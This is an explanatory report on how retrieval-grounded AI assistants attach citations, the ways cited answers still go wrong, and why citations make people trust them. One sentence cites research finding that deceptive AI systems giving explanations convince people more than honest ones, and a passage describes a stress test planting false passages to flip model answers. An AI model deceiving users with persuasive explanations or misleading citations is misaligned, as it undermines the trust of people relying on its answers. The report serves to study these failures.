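# How citations and grounding make people trust wrong AI answers

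## How a retrieval-grounded assistant answers, and what over-reliance means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model then uses them to write an answer. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. An enterprise assistant is an AI assistant that an organisation gives its staff or customers to answer questions from its own documents or a licensed collection. Many enterprise assistants use RAG, and they usually attach citations, which are numbered markers or links that lead from a statement to a document.

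Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. People can replace the index with a newer one, but they can't easily inspect or revise the knowledge a model keeps in its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Organisations had further reasons to adopt the method. A general model has never seen their leave policies or contracts, and Microsoft presents grounding in business data as a safeguard against invented content in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Word, Outlook and Teams.

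### From question to cited answer

In a hypothetical case, an employee asks her company's assistant how many weeks of parental leave she gets. The company used to give 12 weeks and now gives 16. The same document store contains both the current policy and the 2023 handbook it replaced.

The assistant first turns her question into a search query, which might be "parental leave entitlement weeks". *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)*, a guide from Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, describes this process. The model writes the search queries, the system uses them to fetch documents, and the model then generates the answer.

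Lewis and colleagues split every Wikipedia article into 100-word passages, 21 million in all, for the system to search. One neural network converted each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had vectors close together. A second network did the same for the question. The retriever scored each passage by the inner product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) and gave passage *z* a probability for question *x* proportional to exp(**d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*)), where **d**(*z*) is the passage's vector and **q**(*x*) the question's. Microsoft combines this kind of search by meaning with ordinary word matching, and Copilot searches only files the user already has permission to open.

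The formula scores how well a passage fits the question, not whether it is true or still in force, so an outdated handbook can score very well. In the invented case, the handbook's paragraph on parental leave ranks first. The current policy ranks too low to be retrieved because it uses the phrase "family care time" throughout.

The system puts the best few passages into the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. Lewis and colleagues retrieved five or ten passages per question in training; assistants today usually place several together in one prompt. The model writes its answer word by word and can draw on the passages or on its own parameters. Lewis and colleagues counted this as a strength, because the model could sometimes give a right answer that no retrieved passage contained. But someone reading a cited answer can't tell from the screen whether a given word came from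 the passages or from the model's parameters.

Microsoft says that after the model writes a response, Copilot makes further calls to the employer's data and runs safety, privacy and compliance checks. The employee then sees the answer, "According to the Employee Handbook, 12 weeks," with a small number 1 after "Handbook" that links to the 2023 edition.

The link works, and the cited passage does give 12 weeks. This makes it a supported claim, one that the cited passage states or entails, but it is false. If she opens the source, she will take the figure as confirmed unless she notices the date on the cover and wonders whether a newer document exists. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* warns users of a similar problem, that Copilot can give outdated answers if they point it at an earlier version of a file.

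Vendors use "grounding" in two senses. For Microsoft, it means supplying the model with input sources related to the prompt, and Microsoft acknowledges that the response may still contain information absent from those sources. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* applies the term to the finished text and counts a claim as grounded only if the supplied documents wholly entail it. The handbook answer is grounded under both definitions, because neither requires the documents to be correct. The safest reading of "grounded answer" is therefore an answer written using retrieved documents, with no guarantee of accuracy. Grounding language, which is wording such as "According to the Employee Handbook" that attributes an answer to documents, doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

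### Two ways of attaching a citation

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an assistant can add numbered citation markers to an answer. In generation-time citation, the model writes the text and its markers in a single pass. In post-hoc citation, a second pass adds or checks the markers in a finished draft.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a version of the first route. The software splits each document into sentences, and as the model writes, it also outputs pointers to those sentences in a fixed format. The software then converts each pointer into the quoted passage and its location, such as a page number, so the quotation comes from the document rather than the model's retelling. The quoted sentence may still not support the claim beside it.

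Google Cloud's tool is a pure example of the second route. It takes a piece of text and a set of reference documents, treats each sentence as one claim, and returns citations for the sentences that the documents support, along with a support score between 0 and 1. The text can come from a model that never saw those documents or, according to Google Cloud, from a person. This independence lets the tool catch unsupported claims. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", about the film *Titanic*, gets no citation because half of it is wrong. But the tool compares sentences only with the documents it receives, so it would probably return a citation for "12 weeks" if it were given the 2023 handbook.

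Some products offer a choice of when to add citations. Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes a "fast" mode, which adds markers while the model writes, and a default "accurate" mode, in which the model finishes its answer and then produces citations for segments of it. "Accurate" refers mainly to how precisely the markers line up with the final wording. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58% of the approaches that use outside evidence retrieve it before writing and 18% look for it afterwards.

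The timing matters because a citation seems to show where an answer came from, and a citation added later cannot do that reliably. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call post-hoc citations "unfaithful to the model by design". In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that learned the answer in training may cite the first document because it agrees with that answer, or the second merely because it contains the word "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it. A reader who opens the link can judge whether the document supports the statement, but cannot see whether it influenced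 the statement.

In the parental-leave case, suppose the model never used the handbook and wrote "12 weeks" from a general impression left by its training, and a later step then looked for a source. A search for text that supports "12 weeks" favours documents containing that figure, so it would rank the old handbook high and the current policy low, because the current policy contradicts the draft. The search might have exposed the error but would instead supply a citation for it, and the employee would see the same sentence with the same link as before.

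Citing sources while writing the answer reduces this risk but does not remove it. Wallat and colleagues note that such citations may reflect how the model reached its answer, but are not guaranteed to. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, make the same point about search agents, which can give a right answer while citing a source they did not use.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

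The employee's beliefs and actions are separate matters, though researchers have often conflated them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour.

Trust is a person's stated belief that an answer or system is dependable. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating, and the employee might give the assistant six out of seven. Reliance is adopting an answer or acting on it, as she does when she tells her manager she will be back after 12 weeks. High trust often goes with high reliance, but either can occur without the other. She may have little trust in the assistant and use its figure anyway because the personnel office is closed until Monday, or she may trust it and still phone the office because her income depends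 on the answer.

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Microsoft defines over-reliance similarly but includes incomplete answers, and it attributes the problem mainly to the difficulty of detecting mistakes. By this definition, even a careful person can over-rely. An employee who opens the handbook, reads the right paragraph and accepts the 12 weeks has over-relied just as much as one who never clicked. She did some checking, but the source misled her. Checking here means opening or reading a cited source to see whether it supports the answer.

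Link validity, trust in an answer and acceptance of a false answer therefore need to be measured separately. The handbook link is valid, but the answer is false. If the link were broken and the answer gave the correct figure of 16 weeks, an employee who rejected the answer because of the link would be under-relying on the assistant.

Several common measures of reliance don't account for whether the advice was right. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which a person agrees with the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two more. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards it on a continuous scale. All three would be high both for a person who sensibly follows an excellent assistant and for one who blindly follows a bad one.

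A harder disagreement is over how to classify people who already held the wrong belief. Suppose the employee already thought she had 12 weeks when she asked. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, she over-relied, because the advice was wrong and she ended with the wrong answer. The "appropriateness" view, which dates from 2023, requires one decision before the advice and another after it, and it excludes her case because the advice agreed with what she already thought. This separates influence from coincidence, which the traditional view cannot do, but people often turn to an assistant because they have no first answer to give. Of the 22 experiments, ten used the traditional view, ten used the appropriateness view, and two used a third.

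### The acceptance gap

To find out whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, a researcher has to show them both. The acceptance gap is the share of right answers that people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. If they accept 80 of 100 right answers and 60 of 100 wrong ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap is zero for someone who accepts everything or rejects everything, and 100 points for someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones.

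In misinformation research, the same subtraction is called discernment. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) defines it as the proportion of true headlines that participants believe minus the proportion of false headlines they believe. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend judging interventions by how well people discern true content from false. *Engaging with AI* (2025) similarly compares how far people follow an AI's suggestions when it is correct and when it is not.

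Comparing two possible fixes shows why both figures are needed. A company could add the banner "AI can make mistakes" to every answer, or it could instead show the date of each source beside the claim. The figures below are invented.

| Design | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 points |
| Banner on every answer | 65 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 20 points |
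| Source dates beside claims | 78 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 38 points |

In this invented comparison, the banner cut over-reliance by 15 points, but it also cut acceptance of right answers by 15 points. Readers became more suspicious of every answer and no better at spotting the wrong ones. Looking only at wrong answers would have made the banner seem a success. The dates did improve discernment, because they gave readers a reason to doubt the outdated answers in particular.

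*Beyond AI advice* (2026) formalizes this distinction with signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people separate signals from noise. It measures discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. In the theory's standard formulas, discrimination is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and bias is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *H* is the share of right answers accepted, *F* is the share of wrong answers accepted, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A negative bias means a tendency to accept. The banner moves bias from about −0.55 to −0.13, most of the way to neutral. Discrimination falls from 0.59 to 0.51, so by this measure readers become slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the percentage-point gap between *H* and *F*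 stays the same.

The harm from such distrust depends on how often the assistant is right. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, staff using the original assistant accept 720 right answers and 60 wrong ones. With the banner, they accept 585 right answers and 45 wrong ones. The banner prevents 15 errors, but it also leads staff to reject 135 more correct answers, which they must then look up elsewhere or do without. A hospital might accept that trade-off for drug doses, where one error can do great harm, but it is a poor one for questions about leave.

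## How an answer with citations comes to be wrong

An assistant can make a mistake when it searches, reads what it found, writes the answer, or attaches a citation. Even if it does all of this well, the answer can still be wrong because the document it relies on is false. The kind of failure largely determines whether a reader who opens the citation will find the mistake.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, divides the reader's task into checking whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Clicking the link usually shows whether the source exists, and reading the page shows whether it supports the claim. Judging whether it is adequate often takes knowledge that isn't on the page.

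### Finding and reading the document

The parental-leave answer fails only on adequacy, because the handbook it cites is out of date.

A real case resembles the invented one. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. The model ran one search of PayPal's website, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered that he was, citing an outdated article on the site. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. A reader who followed the link would have reached PayPal's own website and probably found Chriss described as chief executive.

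An assistant may also cite different documents from those a person would find by searching. Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries with citations, shown above ordinary search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages that ordinary search ranked in its top five. They relied more on commercial health publishers and less on universities and government bodies, although the differences in source credibility were small.

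*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied trending searches on all subjects. It found that the Overviews' sources were more credible on average than the full first page of results, but slightly less credible than the top three results, which people are most likely to read.

Even when the search finds the right document, the model may not read it. A search engine returns each result with a short extract from the page, called a snippet, and a model can answer from snippets alone. In the leave example, the current policy might appear in the results with the snippet "Employees previously received 12 weeks", while the next sentence on the page gives the new figure of 16.

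To measure this problem, Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, including footballers' clubs, company figures and drug labels. They tested Luna and six configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For nearly every fact, all seven received the same saved list of ten search results, which always included the page with the current value.

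The share of searches in which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Of the answers based on search snippets alone, 6.4% (87 of 1,366) were outdated, compared with 1.3% (8 of 632) when the model opened a page and cited it. The gap was widest for sports, where 20.2% of the open-weight models' answers from snippets were outdated, compared with 2.1% of their answers from pages they opened and cited. Luna opened no page in 9.9% of searches with the saved results but in 53.6% with its normal live search, so how often a model opens a page depends on the search setup as well as the model.

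These rates don't prove that skipping the page causes the errors, because a weak model might both skip pages and make mistakes. The smallest model, qwen3-8b, skipped pages most often and was the least accurate. A further test gives better evidence. On 50 sports claims, gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the page in the search results, and never when the researchers put the same page into its prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the count fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. For qwen3-8b, it fell only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so some models still make mistakes even with the page in the prompt.

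Opening the citation would expose many of these errors. When Walters and colleagues asked open questions and requested a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. They call a citation "unfaithful" when the page contradicts the answer, whereas Wallat and colleagues use the word for a citation the model did not rely on. The sample of 33 is small, but it suggests that a reader who checks an outdated answer will often find the error, unlike the employee with the old handbook.

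The models that failed with the right page in the prompt had apparently picked up some information from it. Walters and colleagues examined three open-weight models using prompts with conflicting information. One prompt contained both a claim that the footballer Anthony Gordon played for Newcastle United and his current Wikipedia page, which gave his club as Barcelona. A language model processes text in successive layers, and the researchers estimated how highly each club ranked as the next word at every layer. When qwen3-8b failed, Barcelona was ahead at first in the upper layers, but Newcastle overtook it in the last ones. In gemma-4-31b, Newcastle rose first and stayed ahead. The researchers say these estimates describe the failure but don't test what causes it.

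A misread passage can produce a claim that sounds almost right. Xu and colleagues found an Overview stating that Artemis II, NASA's crewed mission, orbits the Moon. The cited coverage said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. A careful reader of the source would see the difference, but someone skimming it for "Artemis" and "Moon" might think it confirmed the claim.

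Leaving out a condition can mislead just as badly. If the leave policy grants 16 weeks only after a year's service and the answer just says "16 weeks", a new employee may plan around leave she cannot take. Agnoli and colleagues tested the Overviews on questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content rather than false statements. A reader who opens a citation will discover an omission only if the page contains the missing condition and they read far enough to reach it.

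### Citations that do not support the claim

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations match an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements about the outside world, including obvious ones, that their citations fully support. A statement with no citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

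Suppose the leave assistant makes four statements and attaches five citations.

| Statement | Citations | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parental leave is 16 weeks. | 1, 2 | Citation 1 does, 2 does not |
| Leave can start before the birth. | 3 | Yes |
| Adoptive parents qualify. | 4 | Yes |
| Pay continues in full. | 5 | No |

Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Three of the five citations support their statement, so precision is 60%. Both figures are needed because a system could raise its recall by attaching every page on the internet to every sentence, which would ruin its precision. Liu and colleagues combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, *F*₁, which in this example is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%.

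A citation that supports only part of a sentence can count towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. One source supports only the point about cardiovascular health and another only the point about cholesterol, so both citations count. Neither would count if the sources together left part of the sentence unsupported.

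Neither measure tests whether the answer is true. "According to the Employee Handbook, 12 weeks" scores 100% on both recall and precision.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people judge answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are now several generations old, and the best-known recent figure comes from Google's AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 returned an Overview. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the Overviews into single factual claims and check each claim against the full text of every page its Overview cited. People reviewed a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

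Of 98,020 claims in the Overviews, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned the claim in 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted it in 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another in 1.4%. A typical Overview contained about 12 claims, and 58.1% of Overviews had at least one that was unsupported.

Some of those claims may have had support that the researchers could not see, because they did not read social media and video pages, and weather figures often changed before they captured the cited page. If the social and video pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

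Agnoli and colleagues found far worse results on health questions. They used HallOumi, a program that classifies statements as supported or not, to check each cited statement against its cited pages. It classified 47.1% as supported. Because HallOumi was stricter than human judges, the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated that 56.7% were supported, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the Overview said to keep the child awake. None of the cited pages contained that instruction.

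The two audits' results differ sharply even for health, where Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions, since Xu and colleagues used short trending searches, while HealthBench questions averaged more than 40 words and often described a complicated situation. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, the support rate fell from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex. The graders also differed, and Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the Overview supported it, even in broader terms. An employee's question about leave after an adoption during a probation period is more like a HealthBench question than a trending search, so the 11% figure may be optimistic for her.

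Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) has described SourceCheckup, a test that breaks a model's answer to a medical question into statements and compares each with the sources the model supplied. The researchers tested five leading models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, and found that most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that, in these results, answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

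A citation can also support a claim that the model never took from it, which is the post-rationalisation described earlier. Wallat and colleagues tested for this in Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with retrieved documents. They had the model answer questions with citations, copied a few words from an answer into a document that did not otherwise support it, and asked again. The model cited the altered document 57% of the time if it was a relevant one that the model had not cited before, and 12% of the time if it was a random one.

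Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model and added a control without the copied words. In their example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still available. The citation switched in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. The rates vary too much between models and documents to support a general figure for today's assistants.

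A reader who opened the cartoon summary would see that it does not support the answer. But when a post-rationalised citation happens to support the claim, the reader will find nothing wrong by opening it.

Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews whose statements had better support in their sources were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2% of the points for accuracy and completeness). Post-rationalisation could explain this pattern, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had relied mainly on its training or the web pages were outdated or at odds with medical consensus.

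### False sources and invented ones

An assistant that follows its documents closely will also repeat their mistakes. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often a false passage causes a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. They first asked each of 15 systems a set of questions without any documents and noted which ones it answered correctly. They then supplied a passage with one assertion altered to support a particular wrong answer. For one question, the right answer was *Tomb Raider*, and the altered passage pointed to *Uncharted*, another video game series.

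The instructions made a large difference. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.6 switched to the planted answer about 20% of the time when instructed to treat the documents as the main authority even if they seemed mistaken, and about 8% of the time when allowed to rely on prior knowledge. The averages for seven commercial systems were about 22% and 10%. Four agents trained specifically to search switched much more often, at about 48% and 38%.

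Organisations often want an assistant to put their documents first, and these results show the harm that instruction does when a document is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that it had little benefit. With unaltered passages, the commercial systems were about equally accurate under either instruction. In a separate check on two small models, the stricter instruction increased harmful switches by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points and did not clearly help the models correct answers they had previously got wrong.

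But general-knowledge questions favour a model's memory. No model can know a company's leave policy from training, so an employer has little choice but to tell its assistant to trust the files. If a typing error in the current policy gives 18 weeks instead of 16, the assistant has no better source, and neither does the employee unless she phones the personnel office. The test also shows only how models respond to false statements, not how often real document collections contain them.

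In the crudest failure, the tool invents a source. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. For every excerpt they chose, an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools still fabricated links, cited copies of articles on other sites, and often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. The paid tools gave more confidently incorrect answers than the free ones.

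Fabricated links now seem to be a minor problem in Google's AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues captured text from more than 99% of the cited pages they tried to collect, so nearly all of those links led to a real page. They tested a different product on a different task from the 2025 test, so their result doesn't show that the tools in that test have improved as much.

References written out as text, without a link to a retrieved page, remain less reliable. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with PubMed, a database of medical literature, and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. The rest had errors ranging from small typos to substantially wrong information, so not all of them were invented. The study did not test whether the correctly cited papers supported the claims.

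### What opening a citation exposes

| Failure | What the reader finds | Does opening the citation expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The system retrieved an outdated or wrong document | A real page that states the claim | Usually not, unless the reader notices the date or scope and looks for another document |
| The model read only the snippet | Often a page with a different, current answer | Often yes, but not if the cited page is itself outdated |
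| The model misread or overstated the passage | A narrower, conditional or contrary statement | Yes, if the reader compares the wording closely |
| The citation does not support the claim | A page that omits the claim or contradicts it | It exposes the missing support, but the claim may still be true |
| The source is false | A real page that states the claim | No, the reader needs independent evidence |
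| The source does not exist | A dead link or a title that no search can find | It exposes the invented source at once, but the claim may still be true |

Some citation errors take much more effort to find than others. A reader can spot a dead link in a second, but to spot a contradiction they have to find the relevant sentence in the source. To establish that no source mentions a claim, they have to go through all the cited sources, and the median Overview that Xu and colleagues collected had eight.

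In the cases of the outdated handbook and the mistyped policy, opening the citation can do harm because the page seems to confirm the error. The employee needs a reason to look for a different document, but the citation leads her only to the one the assistant used.

### Fewer errors, or errors that are harder to notice

Nearly half of the sentences in Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit lacked full support, against 11% of the claims in Xu and colleagues' 2026 audit. The difference doesn't show how much citations have improved, because the audits measured support differently. Liu and colleagues failed a whole sentence if any part of it lacked support, and considered only the citations attached to it. Xu and colleagues counted each claim within a sentence separately, and searched every page cited in the Overview. The audits also covered different systems and questions.

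The support rate in the health audit depends heavily on whether uncited statements count. Agnoli and colleagues found 12,175 cited statements they could check and 4,996 uncited factual statements, but left the uncited ones out of their support rate. Counting those as failures, as citation recall does, lowers the corrected estimate from 56.7% to about 40%. That is below the 2023 average of 51.5%, although the health questions were probably harder. Links to nonexistent pages have probably become rarer in products that retrieve sources before writing, but the evidence that claims are now better supported is much weaker.

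Even if errors did fall, people might not be able to spot the ones that remain. Wallat and colleagues argue that invented references are relatively easy to notice, while citations that support the claim but played no part in producing it are hard to detect. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not test it on readers.

A hypothetical example shows how both trends could occur together. Suppose an old assistant makes 30 errors in 100 answers, and 15 of them come with dead links. A newer one makes 10 errors, and only one has a dead link. Readers are better off overall, because total errors have fallen by two-thirds and errors with working links have fallen from 15 to 9. But clicking the link used to expose half of all errors and now exposes a tenth, so someone who learned to trust any answer with a working link would now believe a larger share of the errors she meets.

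As errors become rarer, readers also have to check more claims to find one. At the 11% rate, a reader would need to check about nine claims on average to find one without support, and at the 5.3% rate about 19. Most of those checks would confirm the answer, so she could conclude that checking is a waste of time.

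## Why citations and grounding language work as signs of authority

*Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2023) argues that language models should name their sources, as students and journalists have to. A citation lets readers check a statement, which they often can't do without knowing where it came from. Citations also credit the people who wrote the original text, help explain an answer, and show curious readers where to learn more.

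Shaier and colleagues wanted models to cite their training data, while the assistants described so far cite retrieved documents, but the benefits are much the same. Shaier and colleagues require only that the source support the answer, whereas Wallat and colleagues require it to have influenced the answer. The employee asking about parental leave would probably agree with Shaier and colleagues, since she cares more about whether the figure is right than how the model arrived at it.

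They also propose that software grade each source, partly on whether it is still current. Many existing documents name Barack Obama as the current US president, which was true when they were written. The 2023 handbook is out of date in the same way.

Shaier and colleagues concede that a citation beside a statement makes users more likely to trust it, and that users probably won't check every citation. For the first point they cite a 2015 study of trust and authority in researchers' citing habits, which is weak evidence about chatbot users. But if they are right, a citation can persuade someone who never opens it. Psychologists, philosophers and communication researchers have offered several explanations that could account for this, with different implications for which citations persuade.

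### Endorsement by others

The psychologist Robert Cialdini uses the term social proof for people's habit of using others' behavior as a guide to their own. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to chatbots in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. A citation suggests that an outside source endorses the answer, which makes the answer seem more credible. The researchers expected five citations to raise trust more than one, and relevant citations to raise it more than random ones.

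This stretches the original principle, which is about people seeing others do something, such as use a product. A link to the Employee Handbook doesn't show anyone doing anything. The people who wrote the handbook have never seen the assistant's answer, so they can't have endorsed it. The answer looks endorsed only because software put a number next to a sentence.

### The chance to check

In her public lecture *Trust*, the philosopher Annette Baier describes trusting people as accepting vulnerability and giving them discretion over things that matter to us. She took a similar view in a 1986 article. Monitoring people can reduce the risk, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that past some point, the more we monitor them, the less we trust them. Ding and colleagues give the example of a customer who trusts a mechanic enough to leave the car and go home.

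Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, call this account "trust as anti-monitoring" and apply it mainly to medical AI. They connect the reasons for thinking a system trustworthy with the need to monitor it during use. Ding and colleagues predict from this account that being able to check a citation should raise trust, whether or not the reader checks it, and that actually checking should be a sign of doubt.

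The prediction about doubt follows much more directly from Baier's view than the other prediction does. If trust means accepting a risk, then a link that lets the employee remove the risk makes trust less necessary. For the link to raise her trust, she has to assume something about why it is there, perhaps that nobody would supply the means of exposing a false answer. This is often reasonable to assume about people, because a colleague who is caught misquoting the handbook looks foolish. But embarrassment doesn't deter a language model, which can attach a link to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

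Baier also separates trust from reliance on objects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the owner of an alarm clock relies on it and may be disappointed when it breaks, but the clock cannot betray her. On this view, the employee relies on the assistant but does not trust it. If she trusts anyone, she trusts her employer or the people who built the software.

### Shortcuts triggered by the interface

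*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) explains how the features of websites and devices affect whether people believe what they read there. A feature supplies a cue that brings a rule of thumb to mind, and the reader uses that rule to judge credibility. For example, a reader who sees the American Medical Association's name on a web page about safe sex may apply the rule that experts' statements can be trusted and accept the advice without examining it. This happens only if the reader notices the cue and the rule comes to mind easily and fits the situation.

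Usually readers don't realise that the citations have influenced them and can only say that the answer feels credible. Asking people why they believed a cited answer may therefore not reveal that influence.

Several of Sundar's rules could apply to a cited answer, although he was writing about young people's use of websites, long before today's chatbots. A named official source could trigger the authority rule. A row of five citation numbers could trigger the rule that length implies strength, which Sundar describes for long messages. He also expected a page full of links to make its content seem verifiable and unbiased. Another rule favours machines. In an experiment by Sundar and Nass, people rated identical news stories as better when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them.

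The same feature can trigger opposing rules. Sundar thought that links in a text might make readers stop and consider how the linked page relates to what they are reading, but he also warned that too much choice can overwhelm people. The model can therefore explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers can use it to make predictions only if they specify in advance which rule a citation will trigger.

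### Reasons that add nothing

In a 1978 study, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask people at a copying machine to let them use it first. Some requests included a reason that added no information, which was that the person had to make copies. This empty reason worked about as well as a real one when the favour was small, but it didn't help when the favour was large. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the idea behind the study is that people notice when an explanation is missing, but consider its content carefully only if something prompts them to. Researchers call empty explanations "placebic", after the placebo. Whether the people at the machine were so inattentive has been in question since at least 1985, when Valerie Folkes published a partial replication titled *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*.

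A citation looks like a reason even when the reader hasn't opened it. If it works like the empty excuse, it should make readers trust the answer more whether or not it is relevant, at least when little is at stake. Someone asking about the canteen's opening hours would be satisfied by any citation, but someone planning four months away from work would want to know what the source says.

Research on AI explanations only partly supports this account. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) warns that people can trust meaningless explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports that such systems convinced people more than honest ones did. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked the output of a tool that extracts data from documents, using the full source text, retrieved passages or explanations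 written by a language model. The explanations made them less likely to detect errors. But explanations like these have content, so they show that misleading reasons can persuade people, not that empty ones can.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) comes closer to testing empty reasons, because some of its explanations were random. Adding explanations lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time. No type of explanation made a difference for one that was right 3% of the time. For one that was right 76% of the time, random explanations produced the highest rate of mistrust.

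These people were labelling the same items as the classifier, so they could often see when it was wrong. The employee can't do that with a leave policy she has never read. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) suggests that being able to compare matters. People trusted a model's responses about equally whatever type of explanation came with them, but when they ranked several responses side by side, they trusted those with false explanations somewhat less. An assistant normally gives one answer, so its user has nothing to compare it with.

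### The assumption that someone would have noticed

A reader may also assume that many people have read a publicly available source and that one of them would have caught a serious mistake. No experiment seems to have tested this reasoning for AI citations, but something similar came up in interviews with eight young Americans who use AI, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). One of them judged sources by whether other people had used them before and found them accurate for years. Another thought a link made it seem that the system "actually went in and did research".

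The reasoning is often sound for the source itself, since a widely read page probably has fewer mistakes than an obscure one. But other readers' scrutiny of the source doesn't extend to the assistant's answer. A thousand people may have read the handbook, but none of them has read the sentence the assistant just wrote for this employee. Similarly, earlier readers of the Artemis II coverage couldn't have caught the mistake in Google's summary of it.

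Citations may also matter less than these accounts assume, and the answers may persuade people because they sound right. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users were highly satisfied with cited answers although few of them looked at the references, and it attributes this to the plausibility of the answers. High satisfaction doesn't show whether the citations mattered, because users might have been just as satisfied with the same answers without them.

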